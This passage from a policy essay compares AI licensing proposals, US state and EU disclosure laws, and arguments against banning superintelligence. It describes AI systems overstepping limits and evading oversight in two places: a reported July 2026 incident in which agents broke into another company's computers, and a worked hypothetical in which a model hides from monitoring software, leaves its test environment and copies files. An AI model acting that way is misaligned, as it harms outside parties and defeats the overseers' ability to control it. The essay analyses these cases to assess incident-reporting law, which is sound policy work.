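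In July, Markus Anderljung and colleagues gave the idea a more careful defence in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They thought frontier models were especially hard to regulate because dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse of a model once it is in use, and models can spread widely. Regulation after the fact may therefore come too late. They recommended a process for setting standards, a duty to register and report, and a way to make companies comply. Options for securing compliance included licensing and giving a supervisory authority the power to enforce the standards. Their scheme could therefore include the power to refuse a licence, but did not depend on it.

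Russell stated the principle most firmly in his testimony later that month. He compared AI with nuclear power, aviation, medicines and sandwiches, and said that providers of all of these have to show that their products meet specified safety criteria before selling them. "If that's not possible," he said, "so be it." He wanted a new agency that could make rules without returning to Congress each time. Any system that copied itself or broke into other computers would have to leave the market immediately, and providers would need a proven way to shut down a system and all its copies.

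Richard Blumenthal, the Democrat who chaired the Senate subcommittee, and Josh Hawley, its senior Republican, published a legislative framework in September. Under it, an independent body would license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To keep a licence, a company would need programmes for managing risk, testing before deployment, governing data and reporting incidents. The body could also audit applicants. Congress did not enact the framework, which was short and contained little detail on how officials would decide whether a model had passed its tests.

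### The proposals of 2026

Amodei was slower to support binding controls. He explains in his June essay that nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the risks would take, so a detailed law could have imposed pointless work and missed the real dangers. Anthropic therefore supported transparency laws in several states. He changed his mind after the company's Mythos Preview model showed that AI could threaten the security of important computer systems. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported on 10 June that he wanted President Trump's executive order on AI to go further and make testing mandatory.

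The June proposal would require a qualified third party to test every model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that presented unacceptable risks. Amodei isn't entirely consistent about the burden of proof. He says that a model should stay off the market if it does not meet high safety standards, as an aircraft would. But his detailed list lets the government act once it has determined that the risk is unacceptable, which is closer to a veto. Inconclusive tests would therefore keep a model off the market under the first version but not the second.

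In September, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps to manage the pace of development in *We Must Pace the Frontier*: companies would admit embedded evaluators, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, and democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes a passage in which he said that companies should set standards together in the meantime because passing laws can take time. None of the three steps would let a government refuse an application. Amodei wanted governments to make the evaluators compulsory, but the evaluators would only check and report.

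Anthropic then drafted a bill that would let the US Commerce Department ask a judge to block the release of a model that posed an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage (Neely, 2026, *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*). Officials would have to persuade a court that disaster was close, which reverses the burden of proof in aviation. That may be possible for a model that gives clear instructions for making a weapon, but it would be very hard for a loss of control, since nobody can show that an unprecedented event is imminent.

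Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), is considerably stronger. It sets out five principles for legislation. Companies would have to assess risks before they train a new frontier model and before they use it internally, as well as before release. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test and audit models. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), the authorities could use a clear procedure to stop the training, internal use or release of a model that posed unacceptable risks. Embedded evaluators would also become compulsory.

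The other two principles concern speed. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build its successor, and an agency could extend the wait. Anthropic is trying a voluntary version that lasts 14 days and exempts safety research. The authorities could also refuse to let a company train or deploy a highly capable model if its safeguards had not kept pace, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. This power comes closest to Russell's principle, because a missing safeguard would be enough reason to refuse. But Amodei has not said that a company must have written approval before it begins.

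OpenAI's proposals give governments less power to refuse. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on the federal framework that OpenAI published in June, lists the framework's most important requirements as evaluations for severe risks, comparable transparency reports, third-party audits and a procurement gate, which lets the government decline to buy a system but doesn't stop the company from selling it to everyone else. On 9 September OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, Reuters reported. Such rules would not necessarily involve licensing, since the law can require a company to test a model and publish the results without requiring anyone's approval to release it.

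| Proposal | Could a government refuse permission? | What could it stop? |
|---|---|---|
| Altman, May 2023 | Yes, by withholding a licence | Any effort above a set scale of capability |
| Anderljung and colleagues, July 2023 | Yes, if it chose the licensing option | Deployment, and possibly development |
| Russell, July 2023 | Yes, if the provider failed to show compliance | Deployment or sale |
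| Blumenthal and Hawley, September 2023 | Yes, by withholding a licence | Work on the models covered |
| Amodei, June 2026 | Yes, if it found unacceptable risk | Release |
| OpenAI's federal framework, June 2026 | No | Its own purchases only |
| OpenAI's call for national rules, September 2026 | Not merely because the rules were mandatory | Depends on the rules |
| Amodei, September 2026 | No | Nothing |
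| Anthropic's draft bill, October 2026 | Only if a judge agreed | Release |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Yes, if it found unacceptable risk or inadequate safeguards | Training, internal use or release |

Common Dreams notes that the November proposal has more detail and more explicit limits than those of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI.

### Is there a standard to license against?

Critics of licensing say that nobody understands frontier AI as well as a driving examiner understands competent driving. Neel Guha and colleagues argued in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2023) that disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing all depend on technical and institutional capacities that governments may lack. To license models, officials would need defensible criteria for telling acceptable ones from unacceptable ones. In June 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology found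 that OpenAI's framework relied on evaluation methods, measures of loss of control and a body of certified assessors "that do not yet exist", and said that building them would take several years.

Russell conceded in 2023 that nobody knew how to write a criterion that would prohibit only the systems that threaten human existence. He proposed starting with basic requirements that every safe system must meet, even though meeting them would not prove that a system is safe. A regulator could then reject a model that copies itself without permission or attacks other computers, without needing a complete definition of safety. The agents in the July incident would have failed these requirements.

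Supporters can also point out that the United States began certifying aircraft in the 1920s, when engineers knew far less about why planes crash, and improved its standards with experience. But that experience included a great many accidents. Learning from accidents is reasonable for an AI system whose worst failure would be a costly cyberattack, but much less reasonable for one that might permanently escape human control.

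Russell's reply therefore works only for some systems. Basic requirements would let officials reject models with known dangerous behaviour, but they would not let anyone certify a superintelligence as safe. A regulator that held developers to the burden of proof would therefore still have to refuse every application to build one.

A developer could also meet the wording of a standard without serving its purpose. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports mandatory testing but doubts that the tests or audits would have "teeth". The blogger says Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's transparency law and kept another that governed what it actually did. Separate documents illustrate how a company can treat a legal submission as paperwork, though they are not evidence of deception. The power to refuse a license helps only if officials can ask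 for more evidence and are willing to refuse when they don't get it.

### Who would write the rules?

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control. Established companies have a strong incentive to capture a licensing regulator, because a licence that they can obtain and newcomers cannot is worth a lot of money. *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026), a column in Blaze Media, argues that large companies can absorb compliance costs and influence common standards more easily than new competitors. Neely credits Anthropic with proposing a test that a court could enforce, but adds that a regulated company tends to "set the bar where the proposer can clear it".

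Anthropic has an interest in the outcome. It raised $81 billion when it sold shares to the public on 19 November, eleven days before Amodei published his principles, and its new shareholders would benefit from barriers to competition. But a rule that benefits Anthropic can also be good for the public, and some of these principles would burden the company, which would have to wait up to three months before using its best model to build the next one. Anthropic's interest is a better reason to look closely at the details, such as the threshold of 50 deaths, than to reject licensing altogether.

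Supporters can reduce the danger of regulatory capture by leaving other checks in place. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they complied with the regulations. A captured federal agency could then not protect the industry from state legislatures or the courts. This is a good answer to the worry that officials will be too lenient.

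Officials can also be too harsh, or harsh to the wrong people. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports a complaint by Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, that Amodei spends pages on making AI trustworthy and none on making the regulators trustworthy. The complaint is unfair to the June essay, which limits the blocking power to four risks and asks for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. But Amodei doesn't say what the protection would be, and the details matter a great deal when a single office can halt a company's main product.

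Even without a licensing authority, the government may still restrict AI companies. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes how the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models, citing undefined national security concerns. A licensing law with published criteria, written reasons and a right of appeal could make such decisions less arbitrary. But it would also give a vindictive administration another way to punish companies, so appeals would have to be fast and independent to offer much protection.

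### Small companies and open models

Licensing may unintentionally harm small developers, because lawyers, tests and months of waiting cost a start-up a larger share of its money than they cost Google. Russell thought that licences need not be onerous, and observed that an American restaurant needs about ten kinds of permit, yet roughly 50,000 new restaurants open every year. The comparison is somewhat optimistic, because a restaurant owner can find out in advance what the inspector requires, whereas an AI developer would be applying under criteria that experts still dispute.

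The stronger reply is that a licensing law can exempt most developers. Few start-ups earn $500 million from AI or spend $1 billion a year on research, so Anthropic's framework would exempt nearly all of them. They could also keep building products on a licensed company's model.

Licensing is harder to apply to open-weight developers, because withdrawing a licence does little once anyone can copy the model. Russell's requirement that providers be able to shut down every copy would in effect prohibit developers from publishing any model it covered. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in June 2023 that licensing was neither feasible nor effective. They expected the cost of training to fall until a licensing authority could no longer keep capable models from people who would misuse them. They also argued that licensing would concentrate the technology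 in a few companies, so that a flaw in one widely used model could affect everyone who relied on it.

Supporters can answer that concentration is worth accepting for the few models that could help someone cause a catastrophe, since publication can't be undone. Their answer on falling costs is weaker. Anthropic expects that developers will need less compute to build a dangerous model over time, and its framework would eventually replace the compute threshold with one based on capability. Smaller developers would then be exempt only until they could afford to build a dangerous model.

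## The case for disclosure and audits without a licence

People who favour disclosure think governments know too little to judge well which systems to refuse a licence. They think governments should first require developers to publish how they manage risk, report serious incidents and let outsiders check their work. Developers would still decide whether to release a model. Since September 2025, the governors of California, New York and Illinois have signed laws that roughly follow this approach.

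### Why ask for information first

The fullest official version of the argument is in the opening findings of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53. The legislators observed that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but not all reported consistently or in enough detail to protect the public. They argued that compulsory, standardised reports would give officials timely information and help them respond if a dangerous capability emerged. *What is California’s AI safety law*, from the Washington research institute Brookings, describes this approach as starting with structured transparency and building the evidence that future regulation needs, without halting the development of an important technology.

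The lack of an agreed safety standard is a serious problem for licensing, but a smaller one for disclosure. A licensing standard that is too high keeps useful models off the market, and one that is too low gives dangerous models official approval. If officials ask developers the wrong question, they waste some employees' time and can ask a better one next year. If nobody yet knows what the right rules are, it makes sense to start with rules whose mistakes do less harm and are easier to correct.

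Some academics also think the national debate has skipped this step. Esmer and Ozel (2026), in *The AI Regulation Fight Is About Speed. It Should Be About Measurement*, argue for a standardised, independently verified system to track AI's harms.

Disclosure is also easier to enact. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to test frontier models extensively before launch and be able to shut them down. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* attributes the veto to fears that the bill would make California's AI industry less competitive. Newsom signed SB 53, a transparency law that requires neither the testing nor the ability to shut models down. A modest law that is in force may do more good than a strict one that was vetoed, though this doesn't show that disclosure is the better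 policy.

Disclosure, like licensing standards that improve with experience, depends on small failures coming before any permanent loss of control. The July 2026 incident at OpenAI is some evidence that they will, since it revealed a dangerous kind of behaviour without causing a catastrophe. But a warning helps only if somebody has the power to act on it, and disclosure laws mostly leave it to later legislation to grant that power. The California Legislature acknowledged that safety would also depend on developers "taking due care".

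Supporters therefore need a view about what should follow disclosure. Some see it as the first stage of something stricter, and according to the findings in SB 53, smaller companies' models may need further legislation one day. Developers may prefer to stop at disclosure because it lets them keep control over when they release models.

### What the three states require

The state laws share most of their wording. They define a "frontier developer" as one that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. It is "large" if it and its affiliates earned more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties fall on large developers.

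A large developer must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework that explains how it identifies dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies, how it protects unreleased models from theft and how it manages the models it uses internally. If it makes an important change to the framework, it must publish the change and its reasons within 30 days. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk and describes how far outside evaluators were involved.

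These laws define "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. It excludes bias in recruitment software, which the BBC raised with Warner.

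Officials receive some information that the public doesn't. Large developers send them summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. Developers of all sizes report "critical safety incidents" to them. Both kinds of report are exempt from public-records requests.

The table compares these laws with the European Union's rules, which have a different structure.

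| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| Who is covered | Developers above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Same as California | Same as California | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ FLOP |
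| What the public sees | Framework and model reports | Framework, model reports and a list of registered developers | The same as New York, plus an audit summary and redacted audit report | Summary of training content; summaries of safety documents where needed |
| What only officials see | Internal-use risk summaries and incident reports | Same as California | Same as California | Technical documentation, full safety framework, model reports and incident reports |
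| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Outside check | No duty | No duty | Annual audit | External evaluators, with exceptions |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

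In all three states, a developer has only 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, about an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

The American fines are small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer that just reaches the $500 million threshold. The original version of New York's Act allowed ten times as much, up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York’s AI safety and transparency bill*. The penalty clauses in California and New York also cover only large developers, so a smaller company that fails to report an incident breaks the law but does not face these fines.

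Employees may do more than fines to keep companies honest. California and Illinois prohibit a developer from punishing staff whose job covers safety incidents for telling the authorities about a serious danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must also give these staff an anonymous internal channel for complaints and monthly updates on what the company has done about them. New York's Act has no equivalent section.

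### Registration in New York and audits in Illinois

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Assembly, 2026) creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to administer the law. From 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement with the office and paid its share of the office's running costs.

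The statement mainly identifies the company, its owners and its contacts. The Act does not let the office reject a statement because it considers a model dangerous, so the filing requirement differs from a licence. A developer that doesn't file can face a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which would hardly deter a company with hundreds of millions in revenue. The office's power to make rules may matter more, because the office can consider requiring further reports or publications without a new Act.

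Illinois has a similar registration scheme. It also became the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from transparency to verification. Pritzker said that Congress and the president should pass similar legislation, Capitol News Illinois reported.

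The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large developer to hire an auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can read unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act, although the developer may restrict note-taking and allow access only on its own premises. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any important deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

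Illinois requires AI companies to hire auditors, while California has concentrated on deciding who is fit to be one. Newsom signed two more bills on 9 September 2026. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations to assess the risks of AI systems, and the state must certify such organisations by 1 January 2028, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, CIO Dive reported. *California is deciding who may verify AI* also shows why a state might want to vet auditors, reporting that the evaluation group METR used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI when it investigated the company's July incident.

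The state laws may not last in their present form. IAPP reports that the White House has issued an executive order to limit state AI laws through federal lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding. All three states also let developers meet state rules on incident reports by following equivalent federal rules, once state officials approve the substitute. Illinois will accept a federal substitute only if it includes independent audits.

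### Europe's power over the market

The EU's AI Act (2024) covers more models. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train it, a tenth of the American threshold, regardless of the developer's revenue. The European Commission can also designate other models. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold. It must also evaluate the model, reduce the systemic risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents "without undue delay".

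The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) supplies much of the detail. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show another adequate way of meeting the same legal duties. Signatories send the Commission's AI Office a full safety framework and a report on each model. They must also use independent external evaluators, unless they have searched and found no qualified ones, or the model is similar enough to one they have already shown to be safe.

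The Commission can also go beyond disclosure and intervene in the market. It may demand access to a model to evaluate it. Where necessary, it may request that the developer restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it, and a developer that ignores the request risks a fine. Europe's system is therefore closer to a veto than to a licence. A company could support California's law and oppose this part of Europe's without contradicting itself.

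### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

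Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, published by Brookings, objects that AI companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The criticism seems right, because a company that chooses what its auditor examines can leave out whatever it doesn't want the auditor to find. Illinois law, by contrast, lists what the auditor must cover and entitles the auditor to the materials needed.

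The accord may still have some indirect legal effect. California prohibits developers from making materially misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, so a company that falsely claimed to be keeping its promises might break state law. But a company that openly abandoned the accord would face no penalty under that law.

### An incident during internal testing

Suppose a large developer is testing how well a new model can hack. On Friday 29 January 2027, engineers notice gaps in the monitoring records. By Monday they have established that the model hid its activity from the monitoring software, left the test environment and copied files from another company's computers. Nobody is hurt, and the other company loses $3 million.

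The first thing the developer's lawyers would have to decide is whether this is a critical safety incident at all. The three states define the term in the same way, and it covers four kinds of event:

1. Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or removes them without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
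4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

Nobody was injured, and $3 million is far below the $1 billion in the definition of catastrophic risk, so only the fourth kind is left. The model deceived its developer, and the exemption for evaluations probably wouldn't apply, because the test was of hacking, not deception. Whether the behaviour demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk" is a matter of judgement, and the developer judges first. Suppose the developer decides that it did.

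In New York, the developer would report to the new office in the Department of Financial Services. In Illinois, it would report to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. Each state allows 72 hours, but the period can begin as soon as the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. The reports would be due on Monday 1 February if Friday's records were enough for that, and on Thursday if they were not.

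California gives the developer 15 days from discovering the incident to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services, so if it discovered the incident on Monday, it would have until 16 February. In Europe, the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach to the AI Office, which would make that report due by 6 February. But the AI Act applies to models that companies place on the European market, so it is doubtful whether the developer would have to report to the AI Office on a model it had used only for internal tests.

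The state reports can be short. They give the date, a plain description of the incident and the reasons it qualifies, and the reporting form also covers whether the incident involved internal use. None of the three state laws would require the developer to stop the test or give officials a new power to stop it. But if the developer's own framework said it would suspend testing after such an event, the state could fine the developer for continuing.

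The authorities might not tell the public about the incident for almost a year, and might never name the company. California and New York would include it in anonymised annual reports in January 2028, and Illinois would publish its first such report by January 2029.

If the model in the example had hidden nothing and had left through a badly configured network, with the same damage to the other company, the event would fit none of the four categories. The developer would probably not have to file an incident report in any of the three states. It would have to send officials a summary if it assessed the catastrophic risk from internal use afterwards, but that could be months later. This is a serious weakness in laws meant to provide early warning, because the most useful warnings are failures that happen before anyone is killed or injured.

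### When developers write their own standards

Critics can say that disclosure changes little if each developer decides what counts as acceptable. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their thresholds for dangerous capabilities but doesn't set them. A company could comply with the law by accurately describing a weak safety programme and following that programme exactly. An Illinois auditor might still have to pass the company, because the audit tests compliance with the Act, not whether the model is safe.

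The fines might even encourage vague frameworks, because a state can penalise a developer for breaking a demanding promise but not for declining to make one. thezvi complains that Anthropic keeps one framework for California and another that governs what it does, which is what one would expect under such a rule. A developer may also wait to publish its risk summary until it releases the model, which weakens public pressure because outsiders can no longer influence the decision.

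Supporters can reasonably answer part of this by pointing out that, without SB 53, a company could say nothing or abandon a promise without telling anyone. Under the law, it has to address ten listed topics, from cybersecurity to internal use, so journalists and researchers can compare its answers with its rivals' and notice when one is empty. New York requires developers to explain "in detail" how they handle the same topics, while California requires them to explain only how they approach them. A company that lies about its compliance faces a fine, and its safety staff in California or Illinois can report it.

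These measures do more to prevent secrecy and broken promises than to raise low standards. New York's office can demand more information, and California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of who is covered, but neither power includes setting a maximum acceptable risk. If a developer openly said that its model might cause a catastrophe and released it anyway, the three Acts alone would not stop it. The objection therefore defeats the claim that disclosure is enough, but it is weaker against the case for disclosure as preparation for stricter rules.

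### Helping rivals and attackers

A second worry is that developers will disclose too much. A detailed account of how a model escaped its controls could help someone repeat the escape, and a description of a company's defences could help a thief get around them. Risk assessments also give rivals an idea of what a new model can do.

The laws deal with this mainly by limiting what developers have to publish. A developer can remove from its public documents anything that would endanger its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. The most sensitive reports go only to officials, and the state agencies have to restrict access to the reports on internal use and protect them from intruders. The California Legislature's reason for the secrecy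 was that publishing incident reports could compromise the response to an incident.

This answers the concern about attackers well, provided the agencies can keep the reports safe. It also answers the concern about rivals fairly well, because they learn much more from using a released model than from reading a summary of its risks. But every exemption leaves outsiders with less to check, and the developer first decides what to remove, so a company that wanted to hide an embarrassing test result could call it a trade secret.

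Illinois partly solves this problem by letting the auditor see the unredacted documents. But the developer may redact the auditor's report before it reaches the public, and the copy it must send to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general is also redacted.

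## The case for leaving powerful systems lawful

Disclosure laws let developers decide whether to build and release powerful systems. Most opponents of a ban want developers to keep that choice, and some would also drop the disclosure laws. Some think a ban would lead to more deaths and less prosperity, and others think the systems it targets are a long way off. Others worry that bans and licences would put too much power in too few hands. The Trump administration and some companies hold that existing law and responsible developers are enough.

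### What a ban would give up

When Sanders and Casar announced their bill in September 2026, Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology think tank, called banning advances in AI "a profound mistake". He argued that more capable systems could speed up medical and scientific discoveries, raise productivity and lower costs for American families. He said AI's benefits are "already tangible", while many of the worst risks are speculative. He wanted safety research and testing to continue alongside development, with more support from Congress, and warned that a ban would help China.

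Castro's comparison is uneven because the tangible benefits come from today's AI, while the gains from superintelligence are as speculative as its dangers. His argument works better against the bill's pause, which would stop developers from training or fine-tuning the kinds of advanced systems that people already find useful. The July 2026 incident at OpenAI also makes it harder to call every serious risk speculative.

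The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a more careful version of the argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He has warned about superintelligence for many years and still thinks it might kill everyone. But about 170,000 people die every day, and he expects that a superintelligence under human control could cure diseases and reverse ageing. He therefore compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition rather than to Russian roulette.

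His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, he assumes, the average person has 40 years left to live. If the launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

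(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40.

This holds for any x below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If success added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

In practice people can also wait while researchers make the technology safer, so Bostrom calculates the best delay:

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)].

Here p is the risk of catastrophe if the launch happened today, m₀ is the annual death rate before launch (1/40), and m₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). Safety work reduces the risk by a fraction g each year, and r = −ln(1 − g). If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best policy is to launch at once.

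Suppose that launching today carries a 20% risk that everyone dies, and that safety work reduces this risk by 10% a year. Waiting at first lowers the risk at a rate of about 2.1 percentage points a year. But 2.5% of people die each year, and a launch with an 80% chance of success would have saved most of them, so waiting also loses about 1.9 points. The gain is only slightly larger than the loss, and it shrinks as the risk falls. The best delay is 8.1 months, after which people would launch with a risk of nearly 19%. If people care 3% less about each further year, the distant centuries of extra life count for less, and the best delay rises to 2.6 years.

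The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* cover many other assumptions, including these:

| Risk if launched today | Safety improves 10% a year | Same, with a 3% discount rate | No safety progress, with a 3% discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once |
| 20% | Wait 8.1 months | Wait 2.6 years | Launch at once |
| 50% | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 11.3 years | Never launch |
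| 80% | Wait 13.8 years | Wait 15.8 years | Never launch |

A supporter of a ban could accept the lower half of this table. The best policy can also change abruptly with the assumptions. With a 50% risk and no safety progress, it is best to launch at once if people don't discount the future, and never to launch if they discount it by 3%. Even with that discount, launching at once is best if life after the launch would be twice as good. Nobody has measured any of these inputs, so the model is more useful for showing what people disagree about than for choosing a date.

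Bostrom also argues that the timing of a pause matters more than its length. Until a system capable of AGI exists, safety researchers can work only on weaker ones. Once it exists, they can probe it and perhaps use it to help with the research, so he expects rapid progress on safety at first, then diminishing returns. He would therefore move quickly toward AGI and then be ready to pause before full deployment, typically for months or a few years. A ban on development would rule this out. He also warns that a badly run pause could backfire, for example if governments exempt military work, or if chips and algorithms keep improving and AI advances explosively once the pause ends.

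Bostrom is most comfortable with a pause in which the leading company uses up its own lead, because such a pause ends when a rival catches up. Anthropic's six-week delay in November 2026 was also voluntary, but it came before pretraining, when Bostrom thinks there is less to learn. A pause after training also requires the finished system to stay where researchers put it, which OpenAI's agents did not do in July.

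The Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom's calculation counts only people who are alive now, when extinction would also prevent every future generation. Bostrom acknowledges that he has set future people aside, and notes that his 2003 work found that even very long delays could be worthwhile for their sake. He adds that his paper doesn't by itself support any particular policy. Haggstrom thinks this caveat lets Bostrom avoid responsibility for a conclusion that policymakers might act on.

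Haggstrom's other objection is about consent. He doubts that most people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a thousand-year life, and he thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes the gamble. This seems to be the better objection, because a heart patient chooses surgery for himself, whereas a company that launched superintelligence would be choosing for everyone, including healthy people who would rather wait. Bostrom's arithmetic could be correct without giving the company the right to make that choice.

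A ban would also forgo fewer benefits if narrower AI could provide some of them. Bostrom himself says that if effective anti-ageing treatments came before AGI, a much longer wait could be worthwhile. That supports Harari's preference for controllable tools, but only if such tools can deliver the treatments.

### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor, the Princeton computer scientists who opposed licensing in 2023, think the fear of superintelligence rests on a mistaken picture of AI. Their best-known essay on the subject, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight Institute, 2025), treats AI as a powerful technology that people can absorb much as they absorbed electricity or the internet. In slides for a talk on the essay, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to unfold "over decades".

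They expect this because a new capability doesn't change the economy by itself. Companies first have to build products with it, reorganise work around it and comply with regulations. When they returned to the subject in May 2026, in the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, the available economic figures fitted this view. American growth was about average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in some jobs that had seemed vulnerable.

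Slow adoption does not protect against criminals, who can use a new tool without reorganising anything. Narayanan and Kapoor concede this, and for misuse they rely on resilience, which is society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. When internet worms caused billions of dollars in damage, people built safer browsers and operating systems, fixed flaws faster and paid outsiders to report them, rather than restricting access to computers. Anyone could download automated tools that found flaws on a scale no human could match, but these tools became a core part of the defence. For biological weapons, governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials, measures that work whether or not an attacker uses AI.

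Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with what they call extraordinary intervention. A measure is more extraordinary if it restricts people before anyone has demonstrated harm, burdens companies that are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal democratic processes. A ban passed by Congress would have the first two features but not the third. They also think trying to keep dangerous capabilities scarce would fail. Controls on nuclear weapons work partly because enriched uranium is hard to get, but AI has no equivalent. They estimate that open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. A government that depended on scarcity would have to restrict open models, then perhaps paid access to closed ones and the movement of researchers. If someone then found a cheaper way to train a model, a society that had not prepared would be worse off.

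This is a strong argument for resilience, which would be worth funding under any of the four positions, but it is a weaker argument against a ban. The paper concedes that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended, that short-term restrictions might help, and that the federal government has done little so far. Its examples also mostly involve people misusing AI. A safer browser or a DNA screening service might stop a criminal, but an AI system that plans better than the defenders could look for weaknesses they had overlooked.

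Slow adoption matters even less if the danger begins inside a developer. OpenAI's agents attacked another company in July, and nobody had to buy them or reorganise a business around them first. Anthropic's figure of 26% suggests that AI can spread quickly through AI research while most of the economy changes slowly. *AI as Normal Technology* warned that drastic measures could make matters much worse, but it described the outcome its authors consider typical and gave no probabilities. Supporters of a ban can accept that outcome as typical and still worry about a much worse one, just as people insure their houses against fire although most houses never burn down.

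Rejecting the view that AI is a "normal technology" doesn't commit anyone to a ban. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, agrees that the effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. Its author still sympathises with some of that view's policy conclusions, arguing that the United States must not slow its defences while its adversaries improve their attacks.

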